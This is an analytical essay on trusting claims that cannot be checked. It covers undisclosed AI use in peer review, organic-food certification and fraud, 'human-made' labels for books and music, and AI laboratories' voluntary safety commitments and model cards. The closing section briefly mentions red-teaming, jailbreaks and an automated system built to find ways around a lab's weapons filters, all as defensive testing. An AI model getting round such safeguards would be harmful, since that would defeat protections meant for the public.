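| Hidden marker | Text copied from a model that read the marked PDF | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | AI use that reviewers are willing to admit | 22.5% of reviewers |
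| Pangram | Text that looks partly or wholly AI-written | About 48% of reviews |

The survey figure is a share of reviewers, so it is best compared with the share of reviewers the marker caught. About 63 per cent of the conference's 17,886 reviewers, or roughly 11,300 people, were under the ban, and the marker caught 506 of them, about 4.5 per cent. The survey excluded people who had been caught, so its 22.5 per cent applies only to the remaining reviewers. If respondents were typical of that group, about 2,400 reviewers broke the ban undetected, and the marker caught roughly one violator in six.

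But the respondents may not have been typical. Only 732 said they were under the ban, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Correcting for this overrepresentation gave 23.3 per cent, barely changing the result. The true share would be higher if some violators avoided the survey or denied using AI even anonymously, as they may have. Pangram's figure also suggests a higher share, though it may include some errors and reviewers who used a permitted grammar checker.

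These reviewers had much less reason than journal authors to misunderstand the rules. Polishing a review with a chatbot was a violation, and reviewers saw reminders of their policy on every paper assigned to them. Those who later acknowledged inappropriate or borderline AI use, under either policy, often blamed heavy workloads and a lack of time, though some said they had been unsure what was allowed.

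The ban still restrained some reviewers, though far from all, even though outsiders mostly could not check whether they kept their promise. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy to the ban or the permissive policy. Pangram classified 48 per cent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 per cent under the permissive policy. Because the assignment was random, the ban probably caused the difference. Of the surveyed reviewers who had not used AI and explained why, 62 per cent mentioned following the rules.

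Similar rules have had weaker effects elsewhere. AACR banned AI from peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale found that detections of AI text in reviewers' comments fell in the quarter of the ban, then started rising again. By 2024 the detector was flagging nearly 5 per cent of comments.

### Stigma, ambiguity or low risk?

People may hide AI use because they fear the reaction, don't know what to declare, or expect not to be caught. He and Bu suggest stigma and ambiguity as explanations for their result, and Times Higher Education blamed stigma in its headline. But He and Bu's data come from papers and journal policies, and they did not ask any authors why they hadn't disclosed AI use.

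Ambiguous rules cannot be the whole explanation, since many ICML reviewers broke a rule that had few exceptions. Ambiguity could still explain much of the nondisclosure at journals, where the rules are vaguer. In *Author AI Disclosure*, the JAMA Network's researchers say that disclosure rates are probably low because authors disagree about which uses they should declare. If they are right, a clearer question would raise the disclosure rate even if the stigma stayed the same.

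Fear of the consequences would explain why people admit things anonymously that they hide from editors. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers under the ban admitted AI use in the survey. The JAMA Network also tells reviewers not to put manuscripts into AI tools, and fewer than 1 per cent declared AI use at any of its journals. Medical reviewers may use AI less, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that a reviewer under a ban cannot disclose AI use without confessing to a violation, so the official count would be low however many used it. Fear of punishment is also different from stigma, because a reviewer who broke a ban faces punishment even if colleagues think AI use is respectable.

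The effects of stigma and low risk are hard to separate because each depends on the other. In the honesty condition, stigma adds to what a person gains by hiding AI use, and a low chance of exposure reduces the expected penalty for hiding it. People would have little reason to hide AI use if nobody thought less of them for it, even where nobody checked, and hiding it would be pointless if exposure were certain, however strong the stigma. We therefore can't tell which of the two to change just from finding that many people conceal AI use.

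Staiman says the main reason researchers give him for not disclosing AI use is fear of a bad reaction, but he also meets authors who know that publishers rarely check. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how to design disclosure forms, often described disclosure as an honour system because nothing verified it. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. Hiding the signs of AI would help authors if those signs caused some of the rejections, but not if the manuscripts were simply worse.

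The JAMA Network's disclosure rate more than doubled in 20 months, which could mean that authors became more honest, that they became more familiar with the question or that more of them used AI. AACR's detector flagged 23 per cent of abstracts in 2024 and 36 per cent in early 2025, so rising use alone might account for much of the increase in disclosure.

More demanding rules can both encourage and discourage disclosure. According to RheumNow's summary, JAMA requires authors with reportable AI use to name the software, its version and its manufacturer, give the dates, and describe how and where they used it. This makes it clearer what a disclosure should contain, but disclosing also takes more work and reveals more to a hostile reader. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, instead penalises nondisclosure by rejecting papers whose authors used AI extensively without saying so.

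A publisher could test which of the three explanations matters most by randomly assigning authors to groups. One group would receive a precise list of what to declare. Another would receive a credible promise that editors and reviewers would not see the answer until after their decision. A third would be told that the journal inspects the drafts of one paper in five. If the list raised disclosure most, ambiguity would be the main obstacle. A larger effect from the promise would point to stigma, and a larger effect from the inspections would point to the low risk of being caught.

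## What made organic labels credible, and do "human-made" labels have the same support?

Shoppers pay extra for organic food even though they cannot taste whether it is organic, and buyers of AI-free novels face the same problem. Americans bought more than $63 billion worth of organic products in 2021, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023). Several groups now want a similar label for books, music and crafts made by people. It took about thirty years to get from the first private organic standards to a single federal one, and large frauds still got through.

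### From the farmer's word to federal law

Before any certification existed, health-food shops sold produce based on claims about how it was grown, according to *State and Federal Organic Food Certification Laws* (Bones, 1992). Private organisations, mostly non-profits, began writing standards in the early 1970s, and state governments started their own programmes in the late 1980s. By 2000 there were 53 certifiers, 14 of them state-run, working under what the USDA called a "patchwork of variable standards".

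Organic carrots from two states might therefore have met different definitions of "organic." According to *Implementing The Organic Foods Production Act*, even two certifiers in the same area could define the word differently. The organic industry itself asked Congress for national standards, as FoodReview's *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards* reported.

Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990, but the federal rules did not take full effect until 21 October 2002. False claims continued in the meantime. In 1996, the president of a Minnesota wholesale firm confessed that the firm had been selling ordinary beans and barley as organic (McCluskey, 2000, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*).

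Since 2002, farmers and processors who sell more than $5,000 of organic products a year have needed a certificate from a USDA-accredited state or private certifier. At least seven private certifiers stopped certifying farms rather than seek accreditation. Some objected to new conflict-of-interest rules, which limited the advice they could give growers.

### What an organic inspector checks

A farmer who wants an organic certificate gives the certifier a written plan for running the farm and updates it every year. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart E—Certification*, the farmer must also keep records for five years, open the whole site to inspectors, including any part that isn't organic, and report any prohibited substance that reaches a field, even by accident.

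An inspector visits before the certifier grants the certificate and at least once a year afterwards. The inspector compares the plan with what the farm is doing and can take samples of soil, water, seeds or crops. Most farmers know when the inspector is coming, but certifiers must also make unannounced visits to at least 5 per cent of their operations each year. If certifiers chose farms at random and made only the minimum number of unannounced visits, about 70 per cent of farms would go seven years without one.

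The inspector also checks that quantities add up, which is called a mass-balance audit. Suppose a farm has 500 organic acres that each yield 100 bushels of corn, or 50,000 bushels in total. If its invoices show sales of 80,000, the other 30,000 must have come from somewhere else, and the farmer has to show that they were organic too. The inspector also traces products through the farm's records and back to the last certified business that handled them.

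Laboratory tests play a smaller part. Federal auditors visited four certifiers in March 2010 and found that none periodically tested for pesticide residues, according to USDA (2012). Certifiers must now test at least 5 per cent of the operations they certify each year. In *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025), the National Organic Standards Board, which advises the USDA, reports complaints that these tests rarely find anything and may not be worth the money. The board is leaning towards requiring certifiers to test the riskiest operations instead of letting them choose at random.

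A pesticide residue test cannot establish whether a crop is organic. Pesticides can drift over from a neighbour's field, so the USDA allows farmers to sell food as organic if they did not apply the pesticide themselves and the residue is no more than 5 per cent of the federal limit for ordinary food. The test also won't detect synthetic fertiliser, which the organic rules prohibit.

For its *2010-2011 Pilot Study*, the USDA tested 571 samples of organic fruit and vegetables from shops for about 200 pesticides. It later told certifiers that it had found no residue in 57 per cent of the samples and low, permitted levels in 39 per cent. The other 4 per cent broke the rules. That 4 per cent is not a fraud rate, because some of the pesticide may have arrived by accident and some cheating would have left no detectable residue. The study also covered only six kinds of produce.

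Certification therefore mostly checks how a farmer works, and only occasionally what is in the food. A farmer can break the rules without changing the product in a way buyers would notice. Mark Haines, an Iowa grain seller, received a 33-month prison sentence for mail fraud and conspiracy. According to *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa), his main violation of the organic rules was planting treated seed.

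A certifier that finds a violation sends the farmer a notice, and the farmer can correct the problem or dispute the finding. The certifier or the government can suspend or revoke the certificate in serious cases. The law also allows civil penalties, and prosecutors can bring fraud charges.

### How much monitoring keeps a farmer honest?

McCluskey uses game theory to work out what makes an organic label credible if farmers care only about profit. She concludes that buyers have no reason to trust a label farmers award themselves, even if they trade with the same farmers repeatedly, because buyers who never learn they were deceived cannot punish the deception.

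In her model, honesty needs both repeat purchases and monitoring by a third party. Monitoring discovers the false claim, and the loss of future sales punishes the farmer. Let a be the price of organic food, b the cost of producing it organically and e the cost of producing it conventionally. The farmer stays honest if the chance of being caught, q, satisfies

q ≥ (b − e)/(a − b) × (1 − d)/d,

where d is again the discount factor. The first fraction compares what a farmer saves by cheating with the profit from honest farming.

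Suppose organic corn sells for $9 a bushel and costs $7 to grow, while conventional corn costs $5. If d is 0.9, the farmer stays honest if the chance of being caught each year is at least 0.11. For the novelist in the earlier reputation example, the chance had to be at least 0.22 because cheating saves her more.

McCluskey assumes that consumers never again buy from a producer who is caught. If the farmer could still sell conventional corn after being caught, at a profit of $1 a bushel, the chance of being caught would have to double to 0.22.

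The USDA argues that high organic prices encourage fraud, but in this formula a higher price makes a farmer more honest, because the farmer has more future profit to lose. Both can be right, because farmers and traders have different incentives. Suppose a trader buys organic corn at $8.50 and sells it at $9, while conventional corn costs $6. The trader earns only 50 cents a bushel honestly and could save $2.50 by selling conventional corn as organic, so the chance of being caught must be at least 0.56 to deter cheating. If organic prices rise by $1 at both stages, that minimum rises to 0.78. On this model, monitoring should be strictest among traders, but for years the federal rules let many of them operate without a certificate.

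McCluskey defines q as the chance that monitoring is accurate. If an inspector visits every farm every year but misses most of the cheating, q is still low.

### The Constant case and other frauds

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017. He falsely marketed over 90 per cent of it as organic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). He admitted that the scheme involved at least $142 million in sales, and a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him also went to prison.

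Constant told customers that his grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri, but some of it came from other growers. In other cases he mixed organic and non-organic grain, or the certified fields had been treated with unauthorised chemicals. A mass-balance audit could in principle have revealed the grain he bought in, because he was selling more than his own fields could produce. It would not have revealed the chemicals, because treating a field with them creates no suspicious surplus.

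The grain mostly fed chickens and cattle, so farmers who thought they were buying organic feed sold meat that was not organic. The animal products were "virtually indistinguishable" from conventional ones, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*.

Seven years without detection does not prove that the monitoring was too weak to deter most farmers. If inspectors had an 11 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year, enough to keep the corn farmer in the example honest, 44 per cent of those who cheated anyway would still last seven years.

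The USDA describes another seller, in South Dakota, who pleaded guilty in a case involving $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds. After the government revoked the business's organic certificates, those responsible set up new brokerage firms and were able to carry on because brokers did not need certificates at the time.

Imports were also suspect. A 2017 investigation found that three shipments of "organic" corn and soybeans, each weighing at least 36 million pounds, had come from uncertified producers in the Black Sea region. The original sellers had charged conventional prices. By the time investigators discovered the fraud, buyers had received about 21 million pounds of soybeans from one shipment that had been treated with a prohibited fumigant.

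The USDA then compared the reported harvests of farms in the region with the expected yields of their land. At least 180 operations there, 60 per cent of the total, lost their certificates. The region's share of US organic grain and oilseed imports fell from 49 per cent by value in 2016 to 21 per cent in 2018.

India had a similar drop after the USDA stopped accepting certifiers accredited by an Indian government agency. Of 4,023 operations with US organic certificates in late 2020, only 1,471 still had one after the transition period ended in July 2022. The USDA says this may indicate the extent of violations, but some honest farmers may also have decided a new certificate was not worth the trouble.

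Another weakness is that farms pay the certifiers that inspect them. A certifier that finds many violations may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The rules limit such switching by requiring applicants who have received a notice of violations to show it to the next certifier. Certifiers must also pay for residue tests, usually from their general fees, and the National Organic Standards Board says these costs affect how many tests they do and which farms they test. One person told the board that a freedom-of-information request had shown his certifier tested only domestic clients, although some of the largest scandals had involved imports.

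Nobody has a good measure of overall organic fraud. The USDA assumes that 2 per cent of organic products sold in the United States are fraudulent, a figure it took from studies of food fraud in general. But Constant's sales in 2016 equalled about 7 per cent of all comparable organic corn grown in the country. If over 90 per cent of that corn was falsely labelled, the rate across his whole scheme, his false corn alone equalled more than 6 per cent of that crop. The 2 per cent average could still be right, because fraud may be much rarer in products such as lettuce than in grain.

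### Following the grain between farms

In January 2023, the USDA published the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule to close some of these gaps, and businesses had to comply by 19 March 2024. In the USDA's example, a certified farm grows corn for hens that lay organic eggs, but the corn may pass through an uncertified trader, warehouse and broker before it reaches a certified feed mill. Before the rule, an inspector at the mill could see what the mill had bought but had no right to inspect the uncertified businesses' records.

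Most brokers, traders and importers now need certificates of their own. Truckers remain exempt because the law gives the USDA no authority over transport. Every organic import also needs an electronic or paper import certificate, although one certificate can cover several shipments. The USDA considered requiring one for each shipment but decided the extra cost would bring little benefit.

The rule also made compulsory the mass-balance audits and the 5 per cent minimum for unannounced visits. Certified businesses must write a fraud-prevention plan, and certifiers must share information and trace high-risk products through several businesses. If a farm reports selling 50,000 bushels and its customers report buying 80,000 from it, either the farm's records or the customers' records are false.

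The USDA estimated that about 2,000 US businesses would need certificates for the first time, at a cost of $2,000 each. It put the rule's average annual costs at about $19 million and its benefits at about $33 million, using a 3 per cent discount rate. To estimate the benefits, it assumed that the value of fraud was 2 per cent of the extra money that buyers pay for organic products, or about $109 million a year. It assumed that the rule would prevent half of this, then halved the result because some of the money lost to fraud may be a gain for someone else. If the fraud rate were 1 per cent and the other assumptions stayed the same, the benefits would be smaller than the costs.

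### Four ways to promise "human-made"

The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors and publishers in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had used it for 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Authors sign a licence for each title, guaranteeing that they wrote the text. Non-members pay $10 and prove their identity through an outside company, while the Guild has already verified its members.

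Each book receives a number in a public register. In *Human Authored Certification*, the Guild invites readers to verify a book's human origins in the register, but an entry shows only that a named person signed the licence. The Guild does not vet the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI writing. It can sue people who use its trademark without permission or sign a false guarantee, and it limits how many new titles an author can register in a year.

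Books By People, a British scheme for publishers, likens its certified titles to organic food, calling them "organic literature". Its regular spot checks combine human judgement, a review of the publisher's editorial practices and software that looks for signs of AI. An adviser to the scheme describes these checks in Bad Banana Books' *Books by people vs books by AI* and admits that the scheme also relies partly on publishers wanting to protect their reputations. He reports that Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* passed the software test, but this does not show whether the software would catch a novel written by a chatbot.

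Some independent musicians and record labels use the term "Human-First", which anyone can put on a recording. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music-technology venture HeartMuLa, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that the term is worthless as a signal because nobody can verify it.

Zhu proposes a definition maintained by a neutral body and a declaration on the forms musicians complete when they send music to a distributor. A false declaration would break the contract, and the distributor could close the account. Jeffrey Anthony, who runs a rival certification scheme, replies in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that the form is cheap to run only until someone disputes a declaration. The distributor would then need investigators, evidence and an appeals process, and a musician it rejected could move to another distributor.

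Etsy, an online marketplace known for handmade goods, announced new rules on 22 October 2026. Sellers must show at least one unaltered photograph of the actual item against a real background. They may not use AI to create practical guides such as recipes and crochet patterns, and a listing for a guide must show something a person made by following it. Etsy also bans listings that bots generate without human involvement, but it does not ban AI altogether (Sataua, 2026, *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise*).

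These rules are easier to check than a claim that something is handmade. A buyer can compare the item with its photograph, and somebody who follows a bad crochet pattern will soon notice. But a buyer whose item matches the photograph still can't tell who or what made it. Even listings with obvious problems may stay on the site. One customer received the wrong plans for a picnic table from a listing that used another company's photograph. The customer got a refund, but the listing was still there about a year and a half later.

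| | US organic label | Human Authored | Books By People | "Human-First" music | Etsy's AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Federal standard | Almost no AI-generated text | Written by humans | No common definition | Bans on particular uses |
| **Check before approval** | Inspection of the site and plan | Identity only | Publisher agrees to validation | None | Photograph in the listing |
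| **Later checks** | Annual inspection, some surprise visits and residue tests | Monitoring and reports of misuse | Spot checks | None | Detection tools and reports from users |
| **Main evidence** | Fields, stocks and business records | Signed guarantee | Editorial practices and the text | Artist's word | Photograph and the listing itself |
| **Main deterrent** | Loss of certificate, fines, prosecution | Lawsuit and loss of the mark | Damage to reputation | Public criticism | Removal of the listing |

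### How would anyone discover a false guarantee?

The Authors Guild says it does not run an honour system, citing the guarantees in book contracts, but those usually protect against wrongs that other people can discover. A writer whose book is copied can compare the two texts and has a reason to complain, and the subject of a biography will probably object to an invented crime. A novelist who secretly uses a chatbot may wrong every reader who paid for human writing, but those readers have no matching text or other reason to suspect her.

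The Guild could easily catch a scammer who copies its logo without registering, because anyone can search the register and see that the book is missing, but an author who registers and lies would be harder to catch. The Guild plans to have at least one employee monitor for fraud, and it asks authors and readers to report misuse. A report might come from a co-author who saw the chat logs or a reader who finds a chatbot's instructions accidentally left in the text, but a careful author who works alone can avoid both.

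Suppose the employee examines 50 of 5,000 registered titles each year and can identify one in five of the false claims among them. The chance of catching a particular liar in a year is then 0.2 per cent. If the mark earns her an extra $2,000, the penalty would have to be $1 million for fear alone to deter her. The Guild says the risks will almost certainly outweigh any benefit from misuse, but this depends on the chance of being caught, which the Guild has not estimated.

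Money is also a constraint. The Guild expects that enforcement could easily cost a six-figure sum. It would have collected only $50,000 if the owners of all 5,000 titles had paid the $10 fee, and its members pay nothing extra for the mark.

The guarantee still helps, because a dishonest author must lie outright. The identity check makes it harder for an author the Guild has caught to return under a new pen name. The limit on new titles keeps out people who produce hundreds of books. These measures should work best against mass-produced fakes and worst against an established novelist who uses a chatbot for one book.

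### Where the comparison with farming breaks down

The organic industry began with disagreement over definitions, as "human-made" labelling has now, and a law largely settled it. Something similar could happen with books, but for now the boundary is unclear even within a single scheme. The Guild allows authors to use AI for research, brainstorming and outlining, an exception that Literary Hub criticised. A novelist could therefore take her whole plot from a chatbot and still use the mark if she wrote the sentences herself.

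If AI edits the entire manuscript, the book may or may not qualify. The Authors Guild suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim copyright, and it recommends consulting a lawyer in difficult cases. An author accused of breaking such a rule could plausibly say she misunderstood it.

Musicians disagree even more. Anthony's certificate excludes both generative AI and software that corrects a performer's pitch or timing. A singer who records every note herself and then corrects two of them with software would not qualify, though many listeners would call the song human-made. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and chose a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

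Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that "handmade" is hard to define and even harder to verify at scale. A seller may make an item from scratch, assemble parts that somebody else made, or design it and have a factory produce it, and the results may look the same.

Corn grows for months in a fixed field, so an organic inspector can arrive unannounced while it is growing. A novelist, by contrast, can write anywhere and can get a chapter from a chatbot on her phone in a few minutes, so an inspector who spent a day in her study would learn only how she worked that day.

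A farmer who sells more corn than the land can produce must have obtained the rest elsewhere, but sales records for a 90,000-word novel look the same whoever wrote it. The nearest equivalent check is whether the author had time to write the books. Coral Hart's 370 novels since 2025 average about one every two days, which is faster than anyone could write by hand. However, an author who publishes one AI-written novel a year would easily pass this check.

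Farmers can falsify records too, as Constant's customers discovered, but a false invoice may not match the buyer's copy, the quantity in the warehouse or the size of the field. There is usually nothing independent to check an author's drafts against. She can ask a chatbot for a clumsy first draft and three improved versions, add a few spelling mistakes and crossed-out paragraphs, and save the files over several months. Books By People's review of editorial practices could help if an editor had worked with her from the first chapter. If the publisher received only a finished manuscript, as Boréal did, its records would begin too late to show who wrote it.

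## How far can outsiders trust AI laboratories' safety promises and model cards?

An AI laboratory has many employees and keeps records of its training runs and tests, so it could prove much of what it says about safety, whereas a novelist who works alone may leave nothing for an inspector to find. But laboratories mostly offer outsiders promises and reports instead of proof. A laboratory can sincerely promise to stop training if a model turns out to be dangerous, then drop the promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A report on an existing model, such as a model card, can mislead by omission even if everything in it is true.

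### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marks on AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

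Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments did not specify how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore discover a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to red-team.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, they searched documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found evidence of compliance. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and discussed the rest with their co-authors to settle them. The number of disagreements suggests that the wording left considerable room for interpretation.

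OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, and the average was just over 50. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company may guard its weights well but not describe its defences because the description would help a thief. The 17 per cent therefore measures how much outsiders can know about weight security and is weak evidence of how good that security is. But Wang and colleagues point out that for each of the three security questions,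 at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably disclose more without endangering their models.

High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received those points automatically. All 16 had described what their models can do, but such descriptions also help to sell the models.

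A company could also meet a commitment in a way that achieved little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, as they had promised, but excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked laboratories' safety efforts, thought such a programme arguably still complied. OpenAI had promised to test its models internally. According to a whistleblower who spoke to the Washington Post, it rushed the tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

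The scores also don't measure whether signing changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand, but the White House set up no system for collecting that information.

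### Who kept the Seoul commitments?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

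METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the 20 signatories had published by December 2025.

| Outcome | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else | 2 | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
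| Published no framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Sixty per cent of the signatories kept the part of the promise that anyone can check online. The more important part, never to deploy a model that is too dangerous, depends on what the companies commit to in their frameworks.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could have promised far more than they did, even though low marks are unsurprising for a young industry graded partly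 by the standards of much older ones.

The main problem for outsiders is vague wording. When Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' frameworks, no company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. Most left themselves free on major decisions with phrases such as "may consider", and a company that says it may consider a pause can never break that promise. The grades cover only the documents, so a company may behave more or less carefully than its grade suggests.

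### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic would have to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without this commitment.

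Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. It had also supported a longer laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought that a single company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. It said that defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's purpose.

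Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If his recollection is accurate, employees gave outsiders more confidence in the promise than it deserved, perhaps because they believed it themselves.

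The episode is also evidence of some honesty. Anthropic announced and explained the change before its models reached the levels for which the hardest requirements were meant. The old policy also had effects. Anthropic says that it developed better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply, and switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the company could manage those safeguards, and it withdrew the promise to pause before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise when doing so required a large sacrifice.

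A laboratory might sincerely make a public promise and later break it because keeping it has become too expensive. Suppose breaking the promise would cost $300 million in lost staff and customers, while keeping it would require an eight-week pause. When the laboratory makes the promise, the pause would cost $10 million a week, or $80 million in total, so it expects to keep its word. A few years later, it has far more customers and its rivals are closer behind. The same pause now costs $100 million a week, or $800 million in total, so the laboratory would rather break the promise.

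The laboratory also has a cheaper option, which is to revise the policy in advance and publish its reasons. Doing so may cost it only $100 million, so the promise holds only for pauses that cost less than that. The promise is therefore likely to be weakest in the dangerous situations it was made for, since a model good enough at finding software flaws to help an attacker is also worth a lot to customers, which makes a pause more expensive.

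Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a list of goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty put together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Even so, a goal with a date and a method of measurement gives outsiders something definite to ask about, unlike a statement that a company "may consider" doing something.

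Other companies have revised their frameworks with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

### What can an outsider repeat from a model card?

A reader can test some parts of a report on an existing model but must trust the developer on others. The public-reporting commitment that AI companies made to the White House covers most of what a full model card contains: the model's abilities and limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests, risks to society, and the results of adversarial testing. Some developers add technical details of how they built the model.

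| Part of the card | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Types of input and output | Everything, by using the model |
| Size and internal design | Only if the developer publishes the weights |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Often, if the released version is the one the developer tested and the test needs no private tools or huge budget |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Very little without the training data |
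| Tests for dangerous abilities | Little, because the questions are secret and safeguards block the answers |
| Strength of the safeguards | Partly, by trying to get around them, though a failed attack doesn't prove that none would succeed |
| Training data, computing power and energy use | Almost nothing |
| How staff use the model inside the company | Nothing |

A model that has already seen a test's answers in its training data will get a high score without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. An outsider who repeats the test will get the same high score and be misled in the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 developers it examined adequately disclosed the overlap between test and training data.

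When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can run it without the company's filters, so outsiders can test its dangerous abilities more directly. But the weights do not show what data the model was trained on, and several prominent developers that publish weights disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points out of 100 in the index.

Companies sometimes publish a model card late or not at all. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, it told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, having told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. In both cases, the company relied on a definition that it applied to its own model. The White House commitments also leave room for unreported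 releases. Since September 2023 they have covered only models more powerful than the best one a company already has, so the company can release a cheaper or slightly weaker model without having to report on it.

### Are laboratories disclosing less?

Wan and colleagues' index is the best long-running measure of how much developers disclose. A company can earn up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release.

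| Year | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in procedure. The researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on already published information, and the companies disclosed new information in those reports.

The sharp fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter and added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

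Some companies also disclosed less. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI lost 14 points. AI21 Labs published figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in the criteria can explain. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

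IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so the market evidently does not force developers towards the same level of openness. If unraveling worked here, the low scorers would have published more to avoid the suspicion that comes with silence.

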